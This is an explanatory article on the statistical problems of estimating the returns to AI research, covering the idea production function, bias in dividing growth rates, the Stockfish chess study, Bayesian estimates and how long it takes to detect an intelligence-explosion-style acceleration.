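# Identification and statistical problems in estimating the returns to AI research

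## What the returns parameter is and what data it is estimated from

The returns to research effort, or r, relates the growth of research effort in a field to the growth of what that research achieves. When both grow at a steady pace, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists have used it to study computer hardware, crop yields and the productivity of whole economies.

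The returns parameter matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now do part of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. If AI systems did all of the research, each improvement would enlarge the workforce looking for the next one. But improvements tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on which effect is stronger.

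In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine able to design better machines may not set off an intelligence explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input to research runs short. They disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" set one off.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to show how AI progress could either accelerate or fizzle out. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes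 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling comes sooner than the last. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if the number of papers required exactly doubles each time.

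### The idea production function

Most estimates of r start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write this idea production function as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half as much computing power is enough to reach a given level of performance. I is research input, the amount of effort that goes into improving algorithms. The left side is g_A, the growth rate of A in natural logarithms. If A triples every year, g_A is ln 3, or about 1.10.

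The constant θ sets the general productivity of research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that θ changes how fast A grows but not whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down.

The duplication parameter λ describes how the pace of research changes when more people work at the same time. With λ at 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. With λ at 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because added researchers repeat or obstruct each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' name for this, the "stepping-on-toes effect".

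The fishing-out parameter β describes how fast further gains get harder as A rises. When β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain.

The returns to research are the ratio r = λ/β. In a field with a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth dwindles as A rises because A^(−β) falls. Steady progress therefore needs a research input, I, that keeps growing. On a steady growth path, A grows r times as fast as I.

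### Why a value above 1 means acceleration

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input is proportional to A. Write this as I = cA, where c is a constant, and put it into the equation:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ (cA)^λ A^(−β) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and the growth rate rises with every improvement. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. As long as β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1.

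Suppose, for example, that λ is 1 and the first doubling of A after full automation takes 12 months. The equation implies that each doubling needs 2^β times as much research as the one before, while the workforce is twice as large.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15 years |
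| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 2.6 years |

At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such a result literally. The equation may describe part of the path well and then fail, much as an exponential curve describes the start of a process that later levels off. Chan and colleagues expect r to drop below 1 eventually, because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are.

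The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. In a Forethought example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. When r is above 1, the speed-up depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

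All of this assumes that nothing else holds research back, and in particular that AI researchers would not run out of computing power for their experiments. It also treats A as the efficiency of running AI systems, because that determines how many of them a given computer can run. But most of the historical data concern the efficiency of training them.

### What an estimate needs and what exists

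Estimating r from historical data requires a series for A and a series for I that cover the same years. No direct record of either exists.

Algorithmic efficiency is a latent variable, so researchers have to infer it with a model. Erdil and colleagues describe two ways of doing so and find neither completely satisfactory. The simpler way is to fix a test and a score and track how much computing power it takes to reach that score over time. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that the computing power needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The other way is to fit a statistical model to the performance of many AI systems and derive a single average measure of efficiency from it, which requires simplifying assumptions about how performance depends on computing power and other resources. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency gains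 from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the development process the estimate covers. They add that figures for the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, so the most recent years are among the hardest to measure.

Some progress is not measured by either method. Forethought gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations. The result was clearly more useful, but the gain is hard to express as a saving in computing power.

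Research input is no easier to observe. It includes the time of human researchers, experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas) and, increasingly, the computing power used to run AI systems that do research. A common proxy is the total staff of the leading AI companies, although not every employee is a researcher. Total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues instead count the distinct authors who publish papers in a field. Cunningham and colleagues found no usable data series for the computing power that companies use to run AI systems for research. This missing input may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

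Epoch AI explains that in most areas of software, the best available figure for output is an average rate of progress over several years. Computer chess is an exception because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, publish both the playing strength of successive versions and the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues obtained 255 readings of A and a daily series for I from these records.

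The newest estimate shows how much must be inferred to get a single value of r. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how fast the efficiency of running AI systems grows, mainly from a study of how much computing power models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That study inferred the computing power from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download, after removing the effect of better hardware. Because it covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. For growth in research input, Tadepalli uses staff growth at AI companies, which is 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Both figures are reasonable choices, but they are loose proxies for the quantities in the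 equation.

### Noise, bias and lack of identification

Errors in an estimate of r come from three sources, and more data cures only one of them.

Sampling noise is the scatter that comes from having few or imprecise observations. Software progress is uneven. Stockfish, for example, improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions, so a record that stops in 2019 gives a different estimate from one that stops in 2021. Noise can push an estimate up or down, and it shrinks with more observations.

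Bias is error that more observations don't remove. Suppose that A triples every year and that true research input triples too, so that r is 1. If the available count of researchers only doubles each year, because it leaves out a fast-growing group of contributors, the estimate is ln 3 divided by ln 2, or about 1.6. Another fifty years of the same records would reduce the estimate's apparent uncertainty without correcting the bias. Estimates can also be biased when the measurements are accurate. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as research effort, and Chan and colleagues expect this to push estimates of r upward, since larger computers may have produced some of the progress attributed to researchers.

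A parameter is not identified when several values of it fit the data equally well, and would still do so with unlimited observations of the same kind. If research input doubles every year while A quadruples, the growth rate of A is constant, so A^(−β) I^λ must be constant too. This holds if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, but also if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. The data therefore determine the ratio r = λ/β = 2, but not λ and β separately. After full automation, however, each doubling of A would take about 71% as long as the previous one in the first case and about 84% as long in the second.

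Researchers can reduce bias by using a better measure or by finding a source of variation in research input that is unrelated to how promising the research looks. Economists call a variable that supplies such variation an instrument. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for computer chess without success, and they caution that instruments usually reduce bias but add noise. When the problem is identification, researchers need either a different kind of data, such as a period in which research input rose and fell independently of A, or an assumption from outside the data. If they use an assumption, the estimate depends partly on it. The interval around a published estimate generally reflects only the noise within one chosen model and set of measurements, so it can be narrow and still miss the true value.

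Only a few researchers have estimated r for AI. Erdil and colleagues did so in 2024 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, alongside chess and two other kinds of software. Three more estimates came out in 2025, from Forethought, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Cunningham and colleagues followed in September 2026 and Tadepalli in October. The central estimates that Tadepalli compares all lie between 0.8 and 4, a range that includes both fizzling out and rapid acceleration. Some of these estimates also depend on earlier ones. Forethought relies heavily on the computer vision result of Erdil and colleagues, and Tadepalli takes one of two figures for staff growth from Ho and Whitfill. Any agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent measurements would be.

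## Dividing growth rates, and the error when growth is not steady

The most common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This requires only two averages, which are often all that researchers have. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations.

The method follows from the idea production function. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

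ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

and differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln g_A/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

The left side is the rate at which progress itself speeds up or slows down. Growing research effort pushes it up, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. When the two balance, g_A is constant and λ g_I equals β g_A, so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

If research input triples every year while A doubles, for example, r is ln 2 divided by ln 3, or 0.63.

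Several recent estimates for AI use this ratio. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies it to OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew by 0.85 a year in natural logarithms and spending on computing power by 1.3. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Ho and Whitfill put g_A at 1.1, so the ratio is about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research input both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. Tadepalli divides 0.92 by 0.86 and gets 1.07. All three results are so close to 1 that a small error could change whether r is above the threshold.

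All three also explicitly assume steady growth. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate of software progress "quite weak". They suggest progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cunningham and colleagues think past progress was smooth enough for the ratio to serve as a benchmark, but they don't expect this to last if AI begins to accelerate its own development. They list measuring r outside steady growth as future work.

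### The size and direction of the error

Without the assumption that g_A is constant, the same equation gives

g_A/g_I = r − (d ln g_A/dt)/(β g_I)

The ratio is too high when progress is slowing and too low when it is speeding up. A young field may improve quickly because its easiest ideas are still available, and the ratio then reflects a pace that research effort cannot sustain. In a field where research effort has recently surged, g_A may still be rising towards the rate that the new effort will eventually support, which would make the ratio too low.

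A similar formula holds for averages over a whole period:

average g_A / average g_I = r − ln(g_A at end / g_A at start) / (β ln(I at end / I at start))

The error therefore depends on how much g_A changed between the start and the end, how much research input grew in total, and β. Suppose research input grows 30-fold while g_A doubles. The ratio is too low by 0.2 if β is 1, and by almost 0.7 if β is 0.3.

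A long record reduces the error if research input keeps growing and g_A stays within a limited range. A large λ also helps, because for any given r it implies a large β. Erdil and colleagues prove that if research input rises continuously, the ratio of average growth rates approaches r as λ becomes very large, even when neither series grows exponentially.

### The Stockfish study

The error can be large in practice, as Erdil and colleagues found for the chess engine Stockfish. They derived 255 measurements of A, starting in 2013, from the Elo ratings of successive versions. Elo measures playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Stockfish's developers also publish how much the engine's rating rises when it runs faster, so the researchers could convert rating gains into equivalent savings in computing power. They treated a gain of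 about 100 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year, and research input, measured by daily tests of proposed changes to the engine, grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, far above the threshold for acceleration.

The researchers then estimated r without assuming steady growth. They started from the exact solution of the idea production function between two dates:

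A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β θ ∫ I^λ dt

Here A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, with each day's effort counted as I^λ. Real progress is more erratic, so they added a random element to the gain from each stretch of research. They then used maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This method compares each gain with the level of A and the amount of testing at the time, so it uses changes in the pace of progress that are lost in an average growth rate.

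The results depend on how the model's noise is distributed. If the noise is normal, Stockfish's sudden improvement in 2020 is nearly impossible under the model, which can bias the estimates of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues instead used stable distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution but also allows rare, very large changes, and they restricted the model to upward jumps. Even so, jumps like the one in 2020 were uncommon in simulations from the fitted model.

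| Parameter | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing-out parameter β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| Duplication parameter λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| Returns to research r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of r is about a third of the 2.4 that comes from dividing growth rates. The error formula accounts for the difference. With the fitted parameters, the growth rate of A changes each year by

λ g_I − β g_A = 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 = −0.17

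Dividing −0.17 by β g_I, which is 0.109, gives −1.57. The ratio should therefore exceed r by 1.57, and 0.82 plus 1.57 is 2.39.

This is a consistency check, since λ and β come from the same data and the calculation ignores the random element. But it implies a strong slowdown, with g_A falling to less than a fifth of its initial value over ten years. If testing kept growing by 23% a year, Stockfish's efficiency would eventually grow by only about 19% a year. Its average growth of 55% reflects early gains that the same growth in testing could not sustain.

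Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests helps to explain progress. They rejected the hypothesis that λ is zero, with a p-value of about 0.004. They then fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and used each version to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with a free λ. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part, because with an earlier cut-off the comparison mostly reflected which version happened to predict the jump better.

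The researchers regard this as fairly weak evidence, partly because developers may run more tests when the engine seems easy to improve. The standard error of 0.15 also assumes that the model has the right kind of randomness, and they report that changing this assumption can substantially change all three parameters. Even taken at face value, the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't establish that r is below the threshold. However, they do show that dividing growth rates can make a field with r near 1 seem certain to accelerate.

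### How long it takes growth to become steady

If research input grows at a constant rate, progress moves towards a steady growth path. The speed of this adjustment determines how long a series must be for its growth rates to give a reliable estimate of r.

The calculation is simplest with the doubling time of A, which is D = ln 2/g_A. Combining this definition with the equation for d ln g_A/dt gives

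dD/dt = −λ g_I (D − D*)

where D* = ln 2/(r g_I) is the doubling time on the steady growth path. The gap between D and D* shrinks at the rate λ g_I, so it halves every

ln 2/(λ g_I) years

For Stockfish, λ g_I is 0.392 × 0.23, or 0.09, and the half-life is almost eight years. A decade of data is therefore too short for the growth rates to settle. If the fitted model is right, the doubling time of Stockfish's efficiency rose from about five months to 2.3 years over ten years, and would level off at 3.7 years.

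Research input in AI grows much faster, which shortens the half-life. But estimates of λ vary widely. Chan and colleagues calculated an average of 1.40, while *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, allows values between 0.14 and 1 for software research.

| Field and growth of research input | λ | Half-life of a departure from steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 23% a year | 0.39 | 7.7 years |
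| AI, tripling every year | 1.40 | 0.5 years |
| AI, tripling every year | 1 | 0.6 years |
| AI, tripling every year | 0.3 | 2.1 years |
| AI, tripling every year | 0.14 | 4.5 years |

If λ is 1 or more, three years of steadily growing research input remove almost all of an initial departure. The error in chess would then be a poor guide to the error in AI. If λ is 0.3, more than a third of the departure remains after three years, and the average over those years includes the earlier period when the departure was larger.

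### What this means for estimates of AI progress

The half-life calculation assumes that g_I stays constant, but research input in AI has not grown steadily. Staff numbers at AI companies rose rapidly after the release of ChatGPT, and AI systems have recently begun to do more of the research. Every change in g_I moves the steady growth path, and g_A takes time to adjust.

Suppose that the true r is 1 and that research input, after years of doubling annually, begins to triple annually. Over the next three years, dividing the average growth rates would give 0.87 if λ is 1 and 0.73 if λ is 0.3. Both figures wrongly suggest that progress would fizzle out after full automation. The example assumes that research produces results immediately, and delays would lower the ratio further.

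There are some signs that AI progress has sped up. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Chan and colleagues note that this length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. However, it also reflects growth in the computing power used for training, so it is not a measure of A. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of its growth to better software. The faster doubling could therefore come partly from larger training runs.

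Tadepalli's estimate is so close to the threshold that even a modest change in g_A would matter. With β equal to 1 and research input growing by 0.86 a year, the true r would be about 1.28 instead of 1.07 if g_A were rising by 20% a year, and about 0.81 if g_A were falling by 20% a year.

Existing data could not reliably detect such a change. The main study behind Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Tadepalli gives a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for r, which reflects uncertainty about both growth rates but not the possibility that g_A was changing. The two rates also come from different periods, with the staff growth figure covering mainly the years since late 2022 and the main efficiency study covering April 2024 to November 2025. If staff growth was faster or slower in the earlier period, the ratio would be wrong even if each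 figure were accurate for its own dates.

### Estimating r without assuming steady growth

With frequent measurements of A and I, researchers can estimate λ and β directly, as in the Stockfish study. Linear regression is a simpler option than maximum likelihood. The equation for ln g_A at the start of this section is linear in ln A and ln I, so regressing ln g_A on them gives estimates of β and λ. The regression requires A to rise in every interval, because the logarithm of a zero or negative growth rate is undefined. Longer intervals avoid this problem but blur changes in research input. Erdil and colleagues recommend regression as a first check and prefer maximum likelihood when data are plentiful and the noise model is credible.

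When data are scarcer, a researcher can assume a value for λ and work out β from three readings of A and a record of research input between them. The exact solution of the idea production function supplies the necessary equation:

(A₂^β − A₀^β)/(A₁^β − A₀^β) = (∫ I^λ dt from t₀ to t₂)/(∫ I^λ dt from t₀ to t₁)

Suppose research input triples every year for four years, while A grows ninefold in the first two years and sixfold in the next two. Dividing the average growth rate of A by that of research input gives 0.91. Solving the equation gives an r of 0.80 if λ is 1, and 0.68 if λ is 0.3. Both values are below the simple ratio because progress slowed, and the size of the correction depends on the assumed λ. The method also treats the three readings of A as exact, so an error in the middle one could look like a change in the pace of progress.

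Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of four other kinds of software, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible parameter values and updates it using the data.

| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Median estimate of r from Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.66 | 1.58 |
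| Solvers for logical formulas | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 |

The two methods agree closely for the AI fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their agreement is only weak evidence that growth was steady, because Erdil and colleagues chose their starting assumptions so that A and I would typically both grow exponentially. A single average growth rate doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down, so it cannot correct that assumption if it is wrong.

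## Few data points and noisy measurements

A single average growth rate is also too little data to estimate the idea production function itself, which has three unknown parameters, θ, β and λ. Each period with A measured at both ends and I recorded throughout gives one equation relating the parameters, so an exact solution requires at least three periods. Real progress also varies at random, and even the simplest noise model adds a fourth unknown, the size of the variation. Erdil and colleagues therefore put the minimum at four observations. Their noise model for Stockfish has one more parameter, for the heaviness of the distribution's tails, so it needs at least five.

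The minimum number of observations is enough to produce an estimate, but not a precise one. Stockfish has 255 measurements of A, far more than the minimum, but for AI there is usually only one average growth rate, which counts as a single observation.

That one rate can be estimated from many data points. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell between 2012 and 2023. They gathered results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use about 231. They fitted a formula in which performance depends on model size, the amount of training data and a constant yearly rate of algorithmic improvement. Adding models makes the estimate of that rate more precise, but it still gives only one observation of how A responds to research.

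Splitting the record into four periods would not solve the problem. Each period would have a quarter of the models and cover a quarter of the time, so the standard error of its fitted trend would be about eight times as large. In the results of Ho and colleagues, a growth rate of about 1 a year would then have a margin of error of more than 4.

### How error in the rate of progress passes into r

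Ho and colleagues found that the required computing power halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. When r is estimated by dividing growth rates, any percentage error in g_A produces the same percentage error in r. If research input triples every year, a halving time of 8 months implies an r of about 0.95, and the confidence interval implies a range of about 0.54 to 1.5.

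| Required computing power halves every | g_A per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 5 months | 1.66 | 1.51 |

The range from 0.54 to 1.51 includes both progress that rapidly fizzles out and progress that strongly accelerates, even though the calculation treats the growth of research input as exact. If that growth rate could also be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, independently of the other error, the range would widen to about 0.47 to 1.74.

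Distinguishing an r of 1.2 from 1 at the same level of confidence would require the error in g_A to be almost three times smaller, which would take about eight times as many independent observations. But models are not fully independent, since several often come from the same paper and share its methods. Ho and colleagues therefore used at most three models per paper in their main analysis, which removed about 50 models.

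Chan and colleagues cite a later estimate in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If research input still triples every year, r would be 1.68. This is above the whole range in the table, so either the two methods measure different things or progress has sped up since the earlier data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence for a speed-up. It reports a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but notes that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics. If the pace did change, the interval of 5 to 14 months does not cover the resulting error.

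The most recent measurements can also be the noisiest, because capable models become too good for the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives an example from early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on METR's measure of task length. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or almost a year of progress if task length doubles every three months. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved its own index of AI capabilities to a Bayesian model to improve its uncertainty estimates. Such indices provide repeated measurements, but they do not measure A directly.

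### Random error in the records of A and I

Research input is hard to record accurately, and random errors in the record do more than add scatter. Suppose a researcher regresses the pace of progress on recorded research input. Some of the ups and downs in the record are mistakes that had no effect on progress, so the pace seems to respond less to research than it really does. The estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by

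k = real variation / (real variation + variation from errors)

When the regression also includes ln A, both kinds of variation refer to the part of research input that ln A does not predict. The estimate of λ shrinks to kλ. The estimate of β changes too, because A rises along with true research input and the regression attributes part of that input's effect to A.

If the true values for Stockfish are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, and half of the remaining variation in recorded testing is error, a regression would give about 0.20 for λ and 0.39 for β. The estimate of r would fall from 0.82 to 0.50. The error makes the estimate of r too low when progress is slowing, as in chess, and too high when progress is speeding up. In steady growth, both parameters shrink by the same factor, so the estimate of r is unaffected.

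Changes in how people keep records have a similar effect. Erdil and colleagues give the example of patent counts, which can jump when patent law changes. If a researcher uses patent counts to measure research input, progress will hardly seem to respond to research, and the estimate of λ will be very low.

Errors in A cause a different bias. Suppose A doubles every year, but one reading is 10% too high. Measured log growth will be 0.79 instead of 0.69 in the year before that reading, and 0.60 in the year after it. In a regression, slow growth following a high value of A looks like ideas getting harder to find, which pushes the estimate of β up and the estimate of r down.

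Dividing average growth rates is less sensitive to this kind of noise in the input record. If research input triples every year for five years and the final measurement is 20% too high, the measured growth rate is only about 3% too high. With sparse data, the ratio can therefore be more stable than a regression, although it still assumes steady growth.

### Sudden jumps

When AI efficiency improves in large, sudden jumps, its average growth rate depends on which years the record covers. Suppose efficiency doubles every year and also makes one tenfold jump. A four-year record that includes the jump has an average growth rate of 1.27 a year, compared with 0.69 for a record that misses it. If research input triples every year, the values of r are 1.16 and 0.63. Such jumps may be part of normal progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg found in August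 2025 that, on at least some tests, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

A statistical model with normally distributed noise handles jumps badly because it penalises the square of each deviation. A jump of ten standard deviations adds as much to the penalty as a hundred deviations of one standard deviation each, so the fitting procedure will distort the other parameters if that makes the jump look less extreme. The estimate of λ would rise if developers happened to be running many tests when the jump occurred, and fall if they were running few.

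Distributions that allow rare, large changes reduce this distortion, but researchers have to estimate how rare the changes are, which is hard when a record contains only one or two. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their chess model to data from before the 2020 jump, the estimated noise was close to normal, so the fitted model gave almost no indication of the coming jump.

### Bayesian estimates from one observation

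Erdil and colleagues' Bayesian estimates depend on the prior, the probability distribution assigned to each parameter before the data are used. For λ and β they chose half-Cauchy distributions, which cover all positive numbers and give very large values far more probability than a normal distribution would. Each has a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.078 to 12.7.

These priors imply a prior for r, since r is the ratio of the two parameters. Its density is

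(4/π²) × ln r / (r² − 1)

with a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5. The upper end is about 1,400 times the lower end. A single observation narrows this range considerably.

| Field | Doublings of A on record | 90% credible interval for r | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 13.3 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 10.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 5.4 |
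| Reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Linear programming | 3.2 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 12.6 |

In these four fields, records with more doublings have narrower intervals, as expected, because random variation matters less when the total gain is large.

Much of the narrowing comes from the prior that Erdil and colleagues chose for θ. If θ could take any value, slow progress might mean either that research in the field is generally unproductive or that its returns are low, and one growth rate could not separate the two. They set the scale of θ so that A typically starts out growing r times as fast as research input, so the observed growth rate gives an almost direct estimate of r. They report that this choice matters a great deal. With only one observation, the method tends to attribute slower-than-expected progress partly to diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r.

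The same observation gives much less precise estimates of λ and β individually. For computer vision, the 90% intervals are 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β. The intervals are wide partly because research input and progress rise together, so many combinations of λ and β fit equally well.

### Estimates for three fields of AI

Ho and Whitfill applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in November 2025. They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, although this misses ideas from other fields. For language models they counted papers labelled with both natural language processing and deep learning. They took the growth of A from earlier studies, which gave one average rate for each field.

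| Field | 90% credible interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Chan and colleagues reprint these intervals without naming the fields, but their order is fairly clear. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1, which matches what Ho and Whitfill report for language models. The widths of the first two match those that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the one for language models is the highest.

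Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, convert the first interval into a probability that r is above 1. They choose a log-normal distribution with the same 90% range and get 74%. The same calculation gives about 97% for language models.

Li and colleagues also show how this uncertainty affects forecasts. In their example, AI systems do all the research and software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. If r is above 1, the median time until the equation predicts infinite growth is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. Acceleration is very slow when r is only slightly above 1, and the estimate of r is too imprecise to rule out such values.

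### What the intervals depend on

The interval for language models is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence for acceleration. The Bayesian method behind it allows for randomness in progress itself but treats the recorded growth of A as exact. If the growth rate is as uncertain as Ho and colleagues found, and this error is independent of the others, the 90% interval would widen from 1.07–3.21 to about 0.92–3.73. The probability that r is above 1 would fall only from 97% to 93%, but the interval would include values below 1.

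A larger problem is that one observation cannot test the model. A theory in which algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of research effort would fit a single growth rate just as well. The 255 readings for Stockfish were enough to reject that theory, if the model's other assumptions hold. For language models, the priors allow only positive values of λ, so the method assumes that research drives progress. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results have little value if the model is wrong. Even if it is right, they don't think the intervals capture all the uncertainty that remains after a single observation.

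The priors also affect the result directly. Even a prior with a median of 1, which gives r an equal chance of being above or below the threshold, can have a visible effect when the record is short. This may help to explain why the Bayesian median for linear programming is so far below the simple ratio.

Erdil and colleagues recommend broad priors because a researcher who already knows the data may build that knowledge into the prior and so count the same evidence twice. Their own assumption that growth is typically steady comes close to double counting, since they justify it by what they have observed across many fields.

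Broad priors also create a problem, because they allow values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still reliable when the individual parameters are not. Even if it is, the speed of any acceleration would remain uncertain, because it depends on the individual values of λ and β.

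### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

More frequent observations would help, but even with perfect records, random variation limits how soon anyone could recognise acceleration. Li and colleagues derived this limit in October 2026 for a simple model in which progress consists of separate improvements, each raising A by the same percentage, with random waiting times between them. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate when progress is steady and at a rate proportional to A^ε when it is accelerating, where ε is the difference between λ and β.

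An ideal observer records the exact time of every improvement and then decides which of the two cases applies. The first few waiting times say little, because the rate has barely changed. Later ones are more informative, and the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement raises A by a fraction h, the logarithm of the arrival rate rises by

ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

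each time. For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed to keep the probability of error at 5% in both cases is approximately

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

Li and colleagues set ε to 0.39, the difference between the average λ and β that Chan and colleagues calculated. If every improvement raises A by 10%, ℓ is 0.037 and the formula says the observer needs 29 improvements, while the exact answer is 30. After 30 improvements, A has grown 17-fold and improvements arrive about three times as often as at the start. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, the observer waits 11.4 months on average. The number of improvements needed depends strongly on their size. The observer needs 130 if each one raises A by 1%, but nine if each one doubles it.

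All of these numbers are for an observer who knows the initial arrival rate and exactly how much it would rise with each improvement, and who makes a single decision at the end. They also apply only if any acceleration begins with the first improvement. An observer who checked after every improvement would have more chances of a false alarm and so would need a different rule. An observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, or roughly 48 improvements of 10%, though Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. If the speed-up could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

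Outside observers of AI companies have much less data. They see model releases, each of which combines many improvements, and they seldom know when the company made each improvement. Li and colleagues point out that no summary of the arrival times can be more informative than the complete record. An average growth rate is one such summary, and it contains no information about acceleration unless the observer also knows the starting rate.

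## Separating duplicated effort from harder-to-find ideas

Even a long and accurate record of research effort and efficiency may not separate the duplication parameter λ from the fishing-out parameter β. If effort and efficiency have always grown together, the record would look the same whether added researchers rarely repeat each other's work and ideas get harder to find quickly, or they often repeat each other's work and ideas get harder to find slowly.

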